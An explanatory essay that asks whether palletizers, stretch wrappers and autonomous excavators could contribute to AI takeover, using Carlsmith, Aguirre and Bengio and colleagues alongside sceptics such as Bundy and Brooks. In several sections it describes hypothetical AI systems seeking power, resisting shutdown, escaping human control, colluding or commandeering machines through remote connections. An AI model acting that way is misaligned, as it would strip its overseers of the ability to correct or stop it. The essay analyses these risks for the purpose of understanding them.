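# Industrial robots, autonomous earthmoving machines and the risk of AI takeover

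## The machines, and what takeover means

A palletizer stacks boxes on a pallet. A stretch wrapper winds plastic film around the stack to hold it together on a lorry. An autonomous excavator digs a trench or a pit without a person at the controls. Palletizers and wrappers have been used in factories and warehouses for decades, while driverless excavators are recent. *AES* (2020) presents what its developers call the first unmanned excavator system in real-world use. All of these are single-purpose machines, meaning that the controller (the computer and software that turn sensor readings into movements) does one kind of work, whatever the machine's size or strength.

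AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes and people can no longer reverse it. Few people would expect a stretch wrapper to take over, usually because it does only one thing. The strength of that reason depends on how takeover is defined and on whether the machine is limited only by its program or also by its body.

### Takeover, accident, misuse and job loss

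*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. It distinguishes between kinds of disempowerment. Under domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over what people do. Under incapacitation, people can no longer find food and shelter, form friendships or otherwise build a decent life. Under disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A cruel dictatorship would not count as disenfranchisement, since a human still decides where society goes. Of these, disenfranchisement comes closest to takeover, provided it is permanent.

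*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful human influence with no realistic way of ever restoring it. This could happen even if people remained numerous and prosperous. A warehouse system that locks out its staff for a weekend does not meet the definition, because someone can cut its power on Monday.

Policy documents use the phrase "loss of control" more often than "takeover", and the two overlap but don't mean the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the phrase only for cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It found early signs of the relevant capabilities in the systems of the time, but not at levels that would enable such an outcome. The definition excludes palletizers because they are not general-purpose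 AI systems, which reflects the report's scope and is not evidence about the risk palletizers pose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively cede it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. For example, if AI systems wrecked a country's power grid beyond repair, nobody might be in charge afterwards.

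Takeover requires that AI systems end up in charge, but they don't have to seize control. In this respect the definition is wider than Bales's. It also covers control that people hand over gradually and then cannot get back even though they want to.

The safety report sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, from the sustainable development think tank IISD, lists labour-market effects under systemic risks and loss of control under malfunctions. The scheme therefore separates takeover from misuse and job loss but groups it with ordinary unreliability.

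Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), separates takeover from accident by contrasting the damage a malfunctioning technology does with what follows when people lose control over strategically sophisticated agents that seek power. A system that does not seek power may cause a lot of harm, he writes, but that harm is more easily limited to what it can do with the power it already has, and the system will not try to keep that power when humans move to stop it. A palletizing arm that strikes a technician may kill them, but it can reach only the space around its base, does not resist being switched off, and does no more harm once it stops.

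Misuse differs from takeover in who ends up in control. A government that sent driverless bulldozers to flatten a district would be misusing them, because people would still be in control of the machines. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise treats humans using AI to gain power as a separate concern from AI systems gaining power themselves. The distinction does not rank the dangers. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two as a dilemma: an AI powerful enough to dominate humanity might do so if its goals conflict with human goals, but if its goals match those of its owners, they may hold more power than anyone can be trusted with.

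Job loss is the hardest of these to keep apart from takeover. A wrapping machine that replaces two packers costs them their wages, but they and everyone else keep the same votes, laws and courts, and people can still remove the machine. But the safety report's systemic risks also include risks to human autonomy, and Bales mentions a route to disempowerment in which AI systems spread through so many settings that people can no longer understand the world well enough to steer it. One machine's effect on one workplace is plainly not takeover, though people disagree about whether very many such effects could add up to it.

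### One cycle of each machine

Most packaging machinery is run by a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeats one loop many times a second. It reads every input (a light beam, a switch, the position of a motor), works through its program, and sets every output (a motor on, a valve open). A technician writes the program, often in ladder logic, a notation that developed from wiring diagrams for electrical relays. One line might run the table motor if a load is on the table, the gate is shut, and someone has pressed start. Such a program contains no representation of a warehouse or a customer, and it represents a person, if at all, only as a signal from a sensor.

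The first example is a palletizer built around a robot arm. When a box coming down a conveyor breaks a light beam, the PLC stops the conveyor and signals the arm's own controller that a box is ready. That controller looks up the product's stacking pattern, a table of the position and rotation of each box in a layer, and selects the next free place. It then calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper there, a step that IEEE's overview *Industrial robots* calls inverse kinematics. The controller also runs a feedback loop on each joint, comparing the actual angle with the intended one and correcting the motor. The gripper sets the box down and a counter goes up by one. When the counter reaches the number of boxes in a layer, the controller resets it and raises the target height by one box. Often it also rotates the pattern so that the joins between boxes do not lie over those in the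 layer below.

The palletizer senses only the box at the pick-up point, its own joint angles and its grip on the box. It can move anything within reach that its gripper can hold and its motors can lift. A technician enters the stacking patterns beforehand, and an operator chooses the product at a panel. The job ends when the layer count is complete and the full pallet rolls away.

A stretch wrapper needs even less. A forklift or conveyor puts the loaded pallet on a turntable, where a sensor detects it. The PLC starts the table, and the turning load pulls film off a roll. The carriage holding the roll stays at the bottom for a set number of turns, then climbs a mast beside the table, wrapping the load in an overlapping spiral. When a sensor on the carriage detects the top edge of the stack, the PLC stops the carriage for a set number of turns, then sends it back down. The table then stops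 at its starting position, a clamp grips the film, and a blade or hot wire cuts it.

The wrapper's sensors detect the presence and height of a load, the position of the table and, on better models, the tension in the film. The wrapper can turn the table, raise and lower the carriage, and work the clamp and cutter. An operator sets the number of turns and the tension. The job ends when the wrapper has completed those turns and cut the film.

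An autonomous excavator has a messier task, because every scoop changes the ground. *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (Terenzi and Hutter, 2023) describes a system from ETH Zurich that first maps the site, and a user selects the shape of the hole. One planner chooses a sequence of positions from which the excavator can cover the whole site. At each position, another planner decides where the soil should go, and a digging planner plans the bucket's path for each pass. Valves then feed oil to the hydraulic cylinders, which push the boom, stick and bucket along that path. The cab swings round, the bucket empties, and the next pass begins. In a demonstration on what was then the largest autonomously dug pit on record, digging cycles averaged about 30 seconds, comparable to a human operator's.

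*Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a 2023 case study from the European Union's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA, describes a product in use on building sites. It is based on interviews with staff at the American start-up that makes the system. The controller uses cameras, satellite positioning and inertial sensors to locate the machine and detect what is near it. It can control the excavator's movements inside a geo-fence, a digital boundary around the permitted area. A trained operator decides where the trench goes and starts the machine. The excavator stops digging when the trench matches the plan, and pauses sooner if the cameras detect a pedestrian or the operator takes over, from the cab or remotely. A newer system from Gravis Robotics adds laser scanning and feedback from the hydraulics. Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings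 Physical AI to construction* (2026) reports a demonstration at a Las Vegas trade fair in which a volunteer from the audience directed a 13-ton excavator to dig a trench autonomously. This trade press account rests largely on the company's own description, but it does show that a person still gives the machine its instructions and contributes little after that.

### Fixed programs and learned ones

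The wrapper's program is fixed. Someone wrote each rule, so an engineer with the code can trace why the carriage stopped at a given height. A learned program comes from data. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs fit examples or score well in trials. Nobody writes the individual rules, and an engineer can't find them by reading the numbers.

Real machines mix learned and fixed behaviour. The trenching excavator's pedestrian detector was trained on more than 1.7 million example pedestrians, according to EU-OSHA, but when it detects someone the machine simply pauses. *From Target Selection to Digging* (2026) describes a scaled-down excavator that observes the pile, selects a target and digs using a policy trained on human demonstrations, then unloads by a fixed routine and observes the pile again. An onboard AI computer runs the learned policy, and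 a simple microcontroller handles the low-level control. The machine collected 6.52 kg of material per completed cycle with the learned policy, against 2.68 kg with a fixed digging motion. It completed three runs of five scoops each without human help. The machine and the test were both small, but the reason for using learning is clear enough, since soil differs from scoop to scoop and a fixed motion cannot adapt to it.

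Learning to do one job better does not by itself enable a machine to do other jobs. A policy trained on digging demonstrations digs better than a fixed motion does, but it is no more useful for stacking boxes.

### Narrow program, narrow body

ISO's international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) gives the usual definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", for automation in an industrial environment. A manipulator is an arrangement of jointed or sliding segments, typically an arm. A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps this definition almost word for word.

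The definition of an industrial robot rests mainly on two adjectives, "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose". The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles the industry's statistics, explained them in 2016. Reprogrammable means that people can change the programmed motions without physically altering the machine. Multipurpose means that they can adapt it to a different application by physically altering it, for instance by exchanging a gripper for a welding gun. The IFR's count excludes dedicated equipment, such as automated storage systems and machines that only load machine tools.

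A robot arm stacking boxes is narrow because of its program. The ISO draft distinguishes the task program, which defines the specific job, from the control program, the built-in instructions that define what the robot can do and that usually only the manufacturer can modify after installation. With a different task program, the same arm can take boxes off a pallet or feed parts to a press. A stretch wrapper is narrow in its body too. Its main motions are one rotation and one climb, so it has fewer than three programmable axes, and it has nothing to grasp with. Even very capable software installed on a wrapper could control only a turntable and a roll of film.

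The distinction is not sharp. An arm on a fixed base can reach only what is around it, and one with a suction gripper cannot weld until someone fits a welding gun. Some older palletizers have no arm and instead use pushers and sliding plates to assemble a whole layer and drop it onto the stack. These machines are limited by their bodies nearly as much as a wrapper is. Because "palletizer" names a job, the word alone does not show which kind of narrowness a given machine has.

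Like the robot arm, the autonomous excavator is physically capable of more than its controller allows. The trenching kit in the EU-OSHA study takes two to three hours to fit to an existing excavator. A human operator could already use the same boom and bucket for any digging the site required, but the controller limits the autonomous machine to trenches. Skilled operators still take the difficult jobs, such as work among buried pipes, where they feel for resistance that the system might miss. Of the three machines, only the wrapper would stay harmlessly specialised whatever program it ran. To the extent that the other two are safe because they are specialised, their safety depends on software that people can replace.

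### Autonomy, generality, skill and strength

Autonomy is how long and how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. ISO similarly defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A very limited machine can therefore be highly autonomous, because it only has to perform the tasks it was intended for. Generality is the range of different tasks and situations that a system can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate autonomy and generality from 0 to 5. They also rate efficacy, meaning how much a system can change its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. Their generality scale runs from mastery of one specific task, at level 1, to mastery of all human cognitive tasks, at level 5.

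| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and AI developers have since replaced both language models with far stronger ones. The comparison is still useful because the car ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy but below it in generality, so one property cannot be used to measure the other.

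Applying the scales to factory machines exposes a weakness in them. The lowest working level of autonomy describes a system that conducts a single automated task, while level 4 describes one that performs all its tasks independently in certain circumstances. A wrapping machine that runs all night untended fits both, because the low end of the autonomy scale partly measures generality. The efficacy scale also gives an odd result, since any limited action on physical objects scores 3, which would put a box-stacking arm level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the efficacy grid as a heuristic, and it should be used only as one.

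A general AI is a system that can plan and act across most kinds of cognitive work, including work it was not built for. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions of AI agents, reports the view of Morris and colleagues that physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite for generality. A general AI could therefore exist with no machinery attached.

A system can be strong in autonomy, generality or skill and weak in the others. The driverless trucks at Luck Stone's Bull Run quarry operate autonomously, but they only haul rock. They moved more than two million tons in their first year, according to *Tackle Your Toughest Jobsite Challenges*, a promotional page from Caterpillar, the manufacturer. ChatGPT-3.5 was general enough to translate, give advice and write code, but it needed a person to start each exchange and check the result. AlphaGo was more skilled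 than any human player at Go, but all it could do was place stones on a simulated board.

Physical strength is independent of all of these. One of IFR's examples is an arm with a payload of 1,200 kg, about the weight of a small car. Its payload would be the same whether it was programmed to stack boxes or weld car bodies. The retrofit kit makes an excavator more autonomous without changing its strength.

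## The case that a single-purpose machine cannot take over

A palletizing arm can lift heavy loads and run all night without an operator, yet hardly anyone thinks it could take over the world. The usual reason, that it does only one thing, is shorthand for an argument:

1. Taking over requires planning across many domains against human opposition.
2. The controller of a single-purpose machine can neither represent such a plan nor carry it out.
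3. Therefore no single-purpose machine can take over by itself.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) roughly outline what a takeover would involve. The AI system would plan carefully, gather resources and skills, and gain influence by manipulating public opinion, bribing people and hacking. Finally it would disempower humanity, perhaps with engineered bioweapons. They admit that nobody can predict the actual route, just as nobody can predict which moves a superhuman chess program will use to win. But the premise about planning doesn't depend on the route, because on any route the system would meet people who cut its power, change their passwords, freeze its accounts or send soldiers, and no single skill deals with all of them.

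The premise leaves out takeovers in which people gradually hand over control and cannot get it back, where the AI systems might not plan anything. But people can hand a machine only the decisions it is able to make, and a palletizer decides where boxes go. A firm that gave its palletizer complete discretion would lose control only of the stacking pattern. The conclusion therefore still holds for one machine, although many systems together might take over in this way.

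The premise about controllers concerns both what they can represent and what they can do. A stretch wrapper's program holds a turn count, a film tension and the state of a few switches, and no combination of those values describes a government or a plan to deceive a technician. A learned controller can hold more, but the excavator controller from ETH Zurich has only 55 inputs and five outputs. A wrapper can also act on nothing except its turntable and film. Bengio and colleagues call the range of actions open to a system its affordances. As an example of a mind without affordances, they describe a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world.

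### Capability, planning and awareness

"Planning" is a loose word, since a chess program plans too. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith sets tighter conditions. He is concerned with systems that might seek power over people because it would help them reach their objectives, and he focuses on those with three properties.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. These tasks include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they more or less fully automate the tasks.

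Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make plans that serve an objective, and then acting on those plans. AlphaGo does this, and so do various self-driving cars, as far as Carlsmith understands them. A thermostat and a robot that twitches at random do not, because neither does anything close to using a model of the world to choose an outcome. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also doesn't qualify, unless it chose that text in order to promote an objective.

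A planning system has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. Roughly, it could predict the result of resisting a shutdown or getting more computing power as well as a person could, and it would use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, since they seem to combine a fairly crude route map with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, though he hasn't investigated this.

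All three matter because they build on one another. A planner picks actions that its model predicts will serve its objective. If the model covers power, and power would help, the planner may choose actions that gain power or prevent a shutdown. Capability then determines whether the attempt succeeds. Without strategic awareness, the planner has no basis for choosing such actions. An excavator's planner may compare a great many bucket paths, but it will not consider disabling the stop button, because it searches only bucket paths.

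Carlsmith treats the step from planning to power-seeking as an empirical claim, and he lists it among the places where his abstractions might mislead. He also set the capability condition low because he wanted it to be necessary for danger, not sufficient, and he doubts that any threshold is both. A system could therefore meet all three conditions and still be fairly harmless. This does not weaken the argument that single-purpose machines cannot take over, which relies on the inference that a system that fails the conditions will not seek power in the way he describes.

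Carlsmith's conditions weaken the claim that takeover requires many domains, because none of them demands breadth of skill. He agrees that specialisation makes a system safer. One that excels at one kind of science but is poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy seems to him much less dangerous than a general one, and comparably useful for curing cancer. But he warns that specialists can be very dangerous if they plan with strategic awareness. One that was good at hacking could copy itself widely, and one that was good at science could design a new virus. Neither would have taken over yet, since humans would respond and its one skill might not be enough to defeat them. Still, the examples show that a palletizer is harmless in large part because its skill is stacking boxes, not because it has only one skill.

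### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Carlsmith's conditions leave out how long a system works without supervision, which is central to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre thinks the risks are most acute when a system combines autonomy, generality, and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. He uses the initials AGI, which usually stand for "artificial general intelligence", to refer to these three properties. When he wrote, he thought that only humans combined all three at a high level. The combination is what would allow AI systems to replace people wholesale.

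He gives a test for each property:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts as strong if someone could easily make the system do so.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody specifically trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones.
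- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks.

His examples of strong autonomy include robots and autonomous vehicles, and he also lists autonomous vehicles among systems that lack generality. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is strong in intelligence but not in generality.

Aguirre sees narrowness as useful because people can predict what kind of task a narrow system will do, even when they can't predict the results. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it generally does nothing except play chess. Likewise, an excavator's next scoop may surprise its operator, but the machine will still be digging.

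Aguirre does not conclude that a system is safe because it lacks one of the properties. His proposed regulation gets stricter with each property in which a system is strong. A system strong in none would face no requirements. One strong in a single property might need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before deployment, depending on its use. With two, the developer would have to register the system before training it, and could deploy it only after independent audits and official approval of the safety case. With all three, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety and security plan before training began, and the finished system would need, among other things, a kill switch that nobody could remove. The tier doesn't depend only on the number of properties. He would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier even though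 it was narrow and took no actions itself, which fits the point about Carlsmith's specialists.

*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead of AGI, says that systems with two of the properties carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage. It also warns against taking "tool" to mean "safe". Calling an AI system a tool means only that it isn't inherently unsafe, and the chapter contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A palletizer is like the chainsaw, because it can maim someone who stands in the wrong place but will not pursue them.

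### The knowledge that narrow systems lack

Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that narrow systems are unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control, although they already outperform people at playing chess, predicting protein structures and detecting cancer in medical images. A system trained only on medical images has learned nothing it could use to escape. General systems learn about many subjects and can reason by analogy from one to another, which can give them skills that nobody trained them to have.

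The argument that a single-purpose machine cannot take over rests on reasoning rather than experiments, but it seems right for the machines considered here. A digging policy trained on human demonstrations learns from data about soil and bucket movements, which includes nothing about passwords, courts or the site manager's motives.

Bengio and colleagues also divide dangerous agency into affordances, intelligence (which includes knowledge and reasoning) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that the loss of control they fear requires all three, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Training a system for a narrow task restricts its intelligence, and its builders can also restrict its affordances, for example to driving a car or operating a drug-discovery robot. A wrapper has very little intelligence and very few affordances.

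They conclude that narrow agents "might" be safe to operate if the agents' limits make the risk of losing control small enough. The designer has to choose a domain that gives the system no expertise in persuasion, hacking or anything else that would help it escape. Even then, narrow agents with a drive to preserve themselves could collude, or one of them could find a way to create more capable versions of itself. A lone palletizer has no drive to preserve itself and no means of writing software, so these risks do not apply to it. But they are a reason to take the words "by itself" in the conclusion literally.

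### Five systems against the conditions

The comparison below adds two systems to the three machines. The first is a site-wide fleet planner, which is software that assigns and coordinates the work of many machines on a site (fleet orchestration). The one scored here has a map of the site and a list of jobs, and it can reassign machines without human approval. The second is a general AI agent, which has access to software tools and permission to work on long tasks.

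The top three rows apply Carlsmith's conditions and the bottom three apply Aguirre's tests. Neither Carlsmith nor Aguirre scored these systems, so the entries are judgements that a reader could dispute.

| Condition | Palletizer | Stretch wrapper | Autonomous excavator | Site-wide fleet planner | General AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | No: stacking boxes well grants no power over people | No: wrapping pallets well grants none either | No: even expert digging grants very little | No: better scheduling gives an advantage on one site | Depends on the model: research, hacking and persuasion are in its range, but it must beat the best humans |
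| Agentic planning | No: it looks up the next place in a stored pattern | No: it counts turns and reacts to sensors | Yes: it uses a map of the ground to plan towards a chosen shape | Yes: it compares schedules using a model of the site | Yes: it breaks a goal into steps and carries them out |
| Strategic awareness | No: its data cover boxes and joint angles | No: it has readings and settings but no model | No: its map covers terrain and obstacles | No: it models machines and jobs, not who can shut it down | Yes, if it uses what it knows about power and shutdown in its plans |
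| Autonomy | Strong: it completes pallet after pallet without approval | Borderline: it runs untended, but its steps are few and simple | Strong: it digs a whole trench once an operator starts it | Strong: it redirects machines all day without approval | Strong: it works through long tasks with little oversight |
| Generality | Weak: each new product needs a new pattern | Weak: it can only wrap | Weak: it can only dig | Weak: it directs many machines but makes one kind of decision | Strong: it takes on work it was not built for |
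| Intelligence | Weak: a technician supplies the pattern | Weak: the job has almost no cognitive content | Borderline: it digs at about an operator's pace, but people keep the hard jobs | Possibly strong: it may match an expert dispatcher | Strong, if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks |

All four single-purpose systems lack advanced capability, strategic awareness and generality, but the excavator and the fleet planner can plan, though not about power. Both choose actions by consulting a model, much as a self-driving car does, so "they can't plan" is a bad reason for the correct conclusion that these machines can't take over.

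If the fleet planner schedules as well as an expert dispatcher, it is strong in both autonomy and intelligence, which puts it in a higher tier than its routine job would suggest. Under Aguirre's proposal, its developer would have to register it and submit it to independent audits. A somewhat better excavator would fall in the same tier. The tiers may be too broad, or these requirements may be sensible, given how much machinery a faulty planner could send to the wrong place. Either way, being in this tier does not mean that the planner could take over.

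The intelligence scores are the least certain. Taken literally, the test is only whether a system matches human experts at what it does best, and a stretch wrapper probably wraps pallets at least as well as an expert packer. The entry is "weak" because Aguirre defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He also reserves the term AI for systems that learn from data or experience, so a wrapper or palletizer with a fixed program arguably falls outside his scheme.

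### Strong and unsupervised

A 13-ton excavator with nobody in the cab is dangerous whatever its controller can represent, but this is a different kind of danger from an AI takeover. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A system is mildly autonomous when people give it significant control within its own domain, as they do with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous agent could form its own life plan and revise it in light of experience. Wheeler argues that a superintelligent AI would need full autonomy to turn against human interests.

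He builds on the work of Margaret Boden, who treats autonomy as a matter of degree. On her account, an agent is more autonomous the more its own past experience shapes its behaviour, the more the mechanisms behind that behaviour emerge from within it instead of from a designer, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. A palletizer with a fixed program scores close to zero on all three. A digging policy scores somewhat higher because it has learned, but gains little else if it stopped learning before it reached the site. Removing the operator or fitting a more powerful engine does not make a machine more autonomous in Boden's sense.

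Wheeler's example of harm from mild autonomy is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car, driving itself with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the preliminary accident report, the software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About one second before impact, it determined that the car needed emergency braking, but the car could not do this automatically because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make it behave erratically. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking system.

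After the crash, Uber suspended its self-driving tests on public roads while it reviewed its safety procedures, and the cars returned only when the company sent them back. A heavier vehicle would have done more damage in the crash but would have been no better at resisting the suspension. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up and contain but does not try to avoid the clean-up. Such accidents are still serious, and the computer scientists Alan Bundy and Rodney Brooks consider them a more real danger than AI takeover.

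A single-purpose machine could still cause a catastrophe if its one action were destructive enough. For example, a fixed program connected to a nuclear arsenal could do irreversible damage to humanity without any planning or strategic awareness. On some definitions this would be a loss of control, but it would not be a takeover, because no AI system would be in charge afterwards. The harm a narrow program can do depends on what it operates, and palletizers, wrappers and excavators cannot do damage on anything like that scale.

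### From "cannot take over alone" to "adds no takeover risk"

The argument shows that a single-purpose machine cannot take over. Such machines could still contribute to a takeover, because a more capable AI system could use them to do things it could not do otherwise. People often overlook this and conclude from the argument that single-purpose machines are irrelevant to takeover.

The difference is easier to see in terms of probability. The argument shows that the probability of any one of these machines taking over by itself is roughly zero. The larger conclusion is this:

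P(takeover | the machines exist) − P(takeover | they do not exist) = 0

Here "takeover" means takeover by any AI system, by any route. The difference could be well above zero even if every machine, considered alone, was incapable of it. To reach the larger conclusion, someone has to add three assumptions:

4. No general AI will command the machine.
5. Many such systems together do not add up to a danger.
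6. The machine's scope stays fixed.

Even these arguments don't quite show that the risk is zero. An autonomous excavator might dig the trench for a data centre's power cable and so speed up the development of more dangerous AI. But a human operator would otherwise dig the same trench with an ordinary excavator, so it is reasonable to ignore that sort of contribution.

The assumption that no general AI will command the machine matters because the table scores each machine under its own controller. If a general AI is in command, it supplies the planning and strategic awareness, and the machine only has to carry out its orders. Bengio and colleagues expect that, until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, an AI system that had escaped control would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world. They add that advances in robotics would increase the harm such a system could do.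 One protection is to limit what a machine can reach. Carlsmith's example is a factory robot that may have no access to the outside world. This works better for a wrapper without a network connection than for a trenching excavator that its operator can take over remotely, because an intruder might use the same connection as the operator.

The assumption about many systems cannot rest on each one being narrow, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Under Carlsmith's definitions, a group of systems can count as an agentic planner even if no member plans, and he notes that a suitably coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a quite general agent. Aguirre accepts that generality can emerge in this way but is more hopeful about it. Keep The Future Human recommends composite systems in which no component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the components work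 together. The whole would be highly general and capable, yet strictly controllable. The assumption therefore depends on whether people keep control of how the parts combine, which cannot be determined just from what each part can do. The gradual handover of control raises a similar problem, because it might happen without any single or composite system planning it.

The assumption of fixed scope is the easiest to overlook, because "single-purpose" sounds like a permanent fact about a machine. That is nearly true of a wrapping machine, but for an arm or an excavator the term mostly describes the current software. Carlsmith gives economic reasons to expect that software to broaden. Buyers would rather not replace their robots whenever they redesign the factory or change the product. Developers may also find that the most efficient route to widespread automation is to build general systems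 that learn new tasks quickly and then specialise them. An excavator with such a controller might do nothing but dig all year and still not be narrow in the sense the argument requires.

Aguirre's test for autonomy counts what someone could easily make a system do, as well as what it already does, but his test for generality has no such clause. He would exempt narrow systems from the strictest legal liability if their scope is fixed, but he does not specify how hard that scope must be to change. He sets a stricter standard in his discussion of tools, where he asks for guarantees that limit what an autonomous system can do. By a guarantee he means a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number. The statement "This arm only stacks boxes" would become a guarantee if someone could estimate how likely the arm is to receive a more general controller during its working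 life, and could defend the estimate.

One assumption can fail while another holds. A quarry could disconnect its excavators from every outside network and still install controllers that can handle a wider range of tasks the following year. Even if an assumption fails, the added risk may be small, because an AI system that could already defeat human opposition through hacking and persuasion might gain very little from a few thousand palletizing robots.

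## The view that the real danger is accidents

Some AI researchers agree with Carlsmith and Aguirre that palletizers and excavators cannot take over, because they think no AI system of any kind is close to threatening humanity. They worry instead about the harm done by machines that understand too little. If they are right, no general AI will control industrial machines any time soon, and worrying about takeover would distract people from the workers whom these machines already injure and kill.

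### Too dumb, not too smart

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, put this view most plainly in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017, dated June 2016). He thinks there are many kinds of intelligence, not a single scale on which AI is climbing towards and past the human level. In his view, AI systems are very good in narrow areas and useless elsewhere. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. Boss, which won a 2007 contest for self-driving cars, could only drive.

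Bundy thinks the danger comes from people overestimating AI systems. A person who could beat everyone at Go would probably be clever in other ways, so people expect the same of a Go program. They then rely on AI systems for tasks the systems weren't designed for. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to diagnose. Bundy argues that such errors threaten individuals but not humanity. He wants designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when a task falls outside them.

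He allows one exception, for giving a dumb machine control of weapons of mass destruction. The American Strategic Defense Initiative, proposed in 1983, would have detected Soviet missiles by satellite and destroyed them with lasers within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that a false alarm would probably start the war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, but people were there to stop any retaliation.

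The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, attributes the same misjudgement to confusing performance with competence. If a stranger says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume the stranger also knows the shape of a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old could play. Brooks (2017) wrote that an image-labelling program could produce the same caption without knowing any of this. In an interview for *Why AI Won't Overtake the World, but Is Worth Watching* (Anandan, 2018), he made the same point about a video of a humanoid robot doing a backflip, which had alarmed many viewers. He said the robot did not know that it was doing a backflip, or even what "upside down" meant.

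Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, told Anandan for the same article that the famous people warning of takeover were clever, but that people who work with robots know how far real robots are from the ones in films. He preferred to think about "multiplicity", meaning varied groups of people and machines that solve problems together. Pieter Abbeel, another Berkeley roboticist quoted in the article, was less dismissive. He said that some of the fear could be justified for systems trained to pursue a goal, because someone might give them the wrong one.

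Brooks answers that worry by discussing the well-known thought experiment about an AI system that turns all available matter into paper clips because its only goal is to make more of them. He argues that no such program could exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. This is his weakest argument, because Carlsmith's concern is with systems that understand what people want and have a different objective. Understanding would help such a system get round human opposition, and Brooks's essay doesn't show that it would also make the system stop.

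### What has changed since 2018

The sceptics were describing the AI of 2016 to 2018, and some of the limits they relied on no longer exist. Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models now write, explain and repair far longer programs. They can also answer his questions about a photograph of people playing Frisbee. Bundy observed that every successful AI application was narrow, which stopped being true with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT-3.5. Brooks told Anandan that after 60 years of work on context, AI was "nowhere near there". That claim is hard to defend now that AI systems can follow a long conversation, though they still make mistakes that a sensible person would not.

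Goldberg's point about who is worried is also weaker now. Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern machine learning, has given one of the most detailed accounts of how a takeover might happen. But he isn't a roboticist, and Goldberg may still be right that people outside robotics underestimate how hard physical work is for machines.

Brooks's observations about factories do not depend on the limits of AI, so they have held up better. He wrote that new factories still ran on programmable logic controllers, a technology from 1968, and that he regularly saw equipment that was decades old. Changing the flow of control usually took consultants weeks, and then teams of tradespeople had to rewire the hardware. One major manufacturer told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He concluded that people would be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come", regardless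 of progress in AI.

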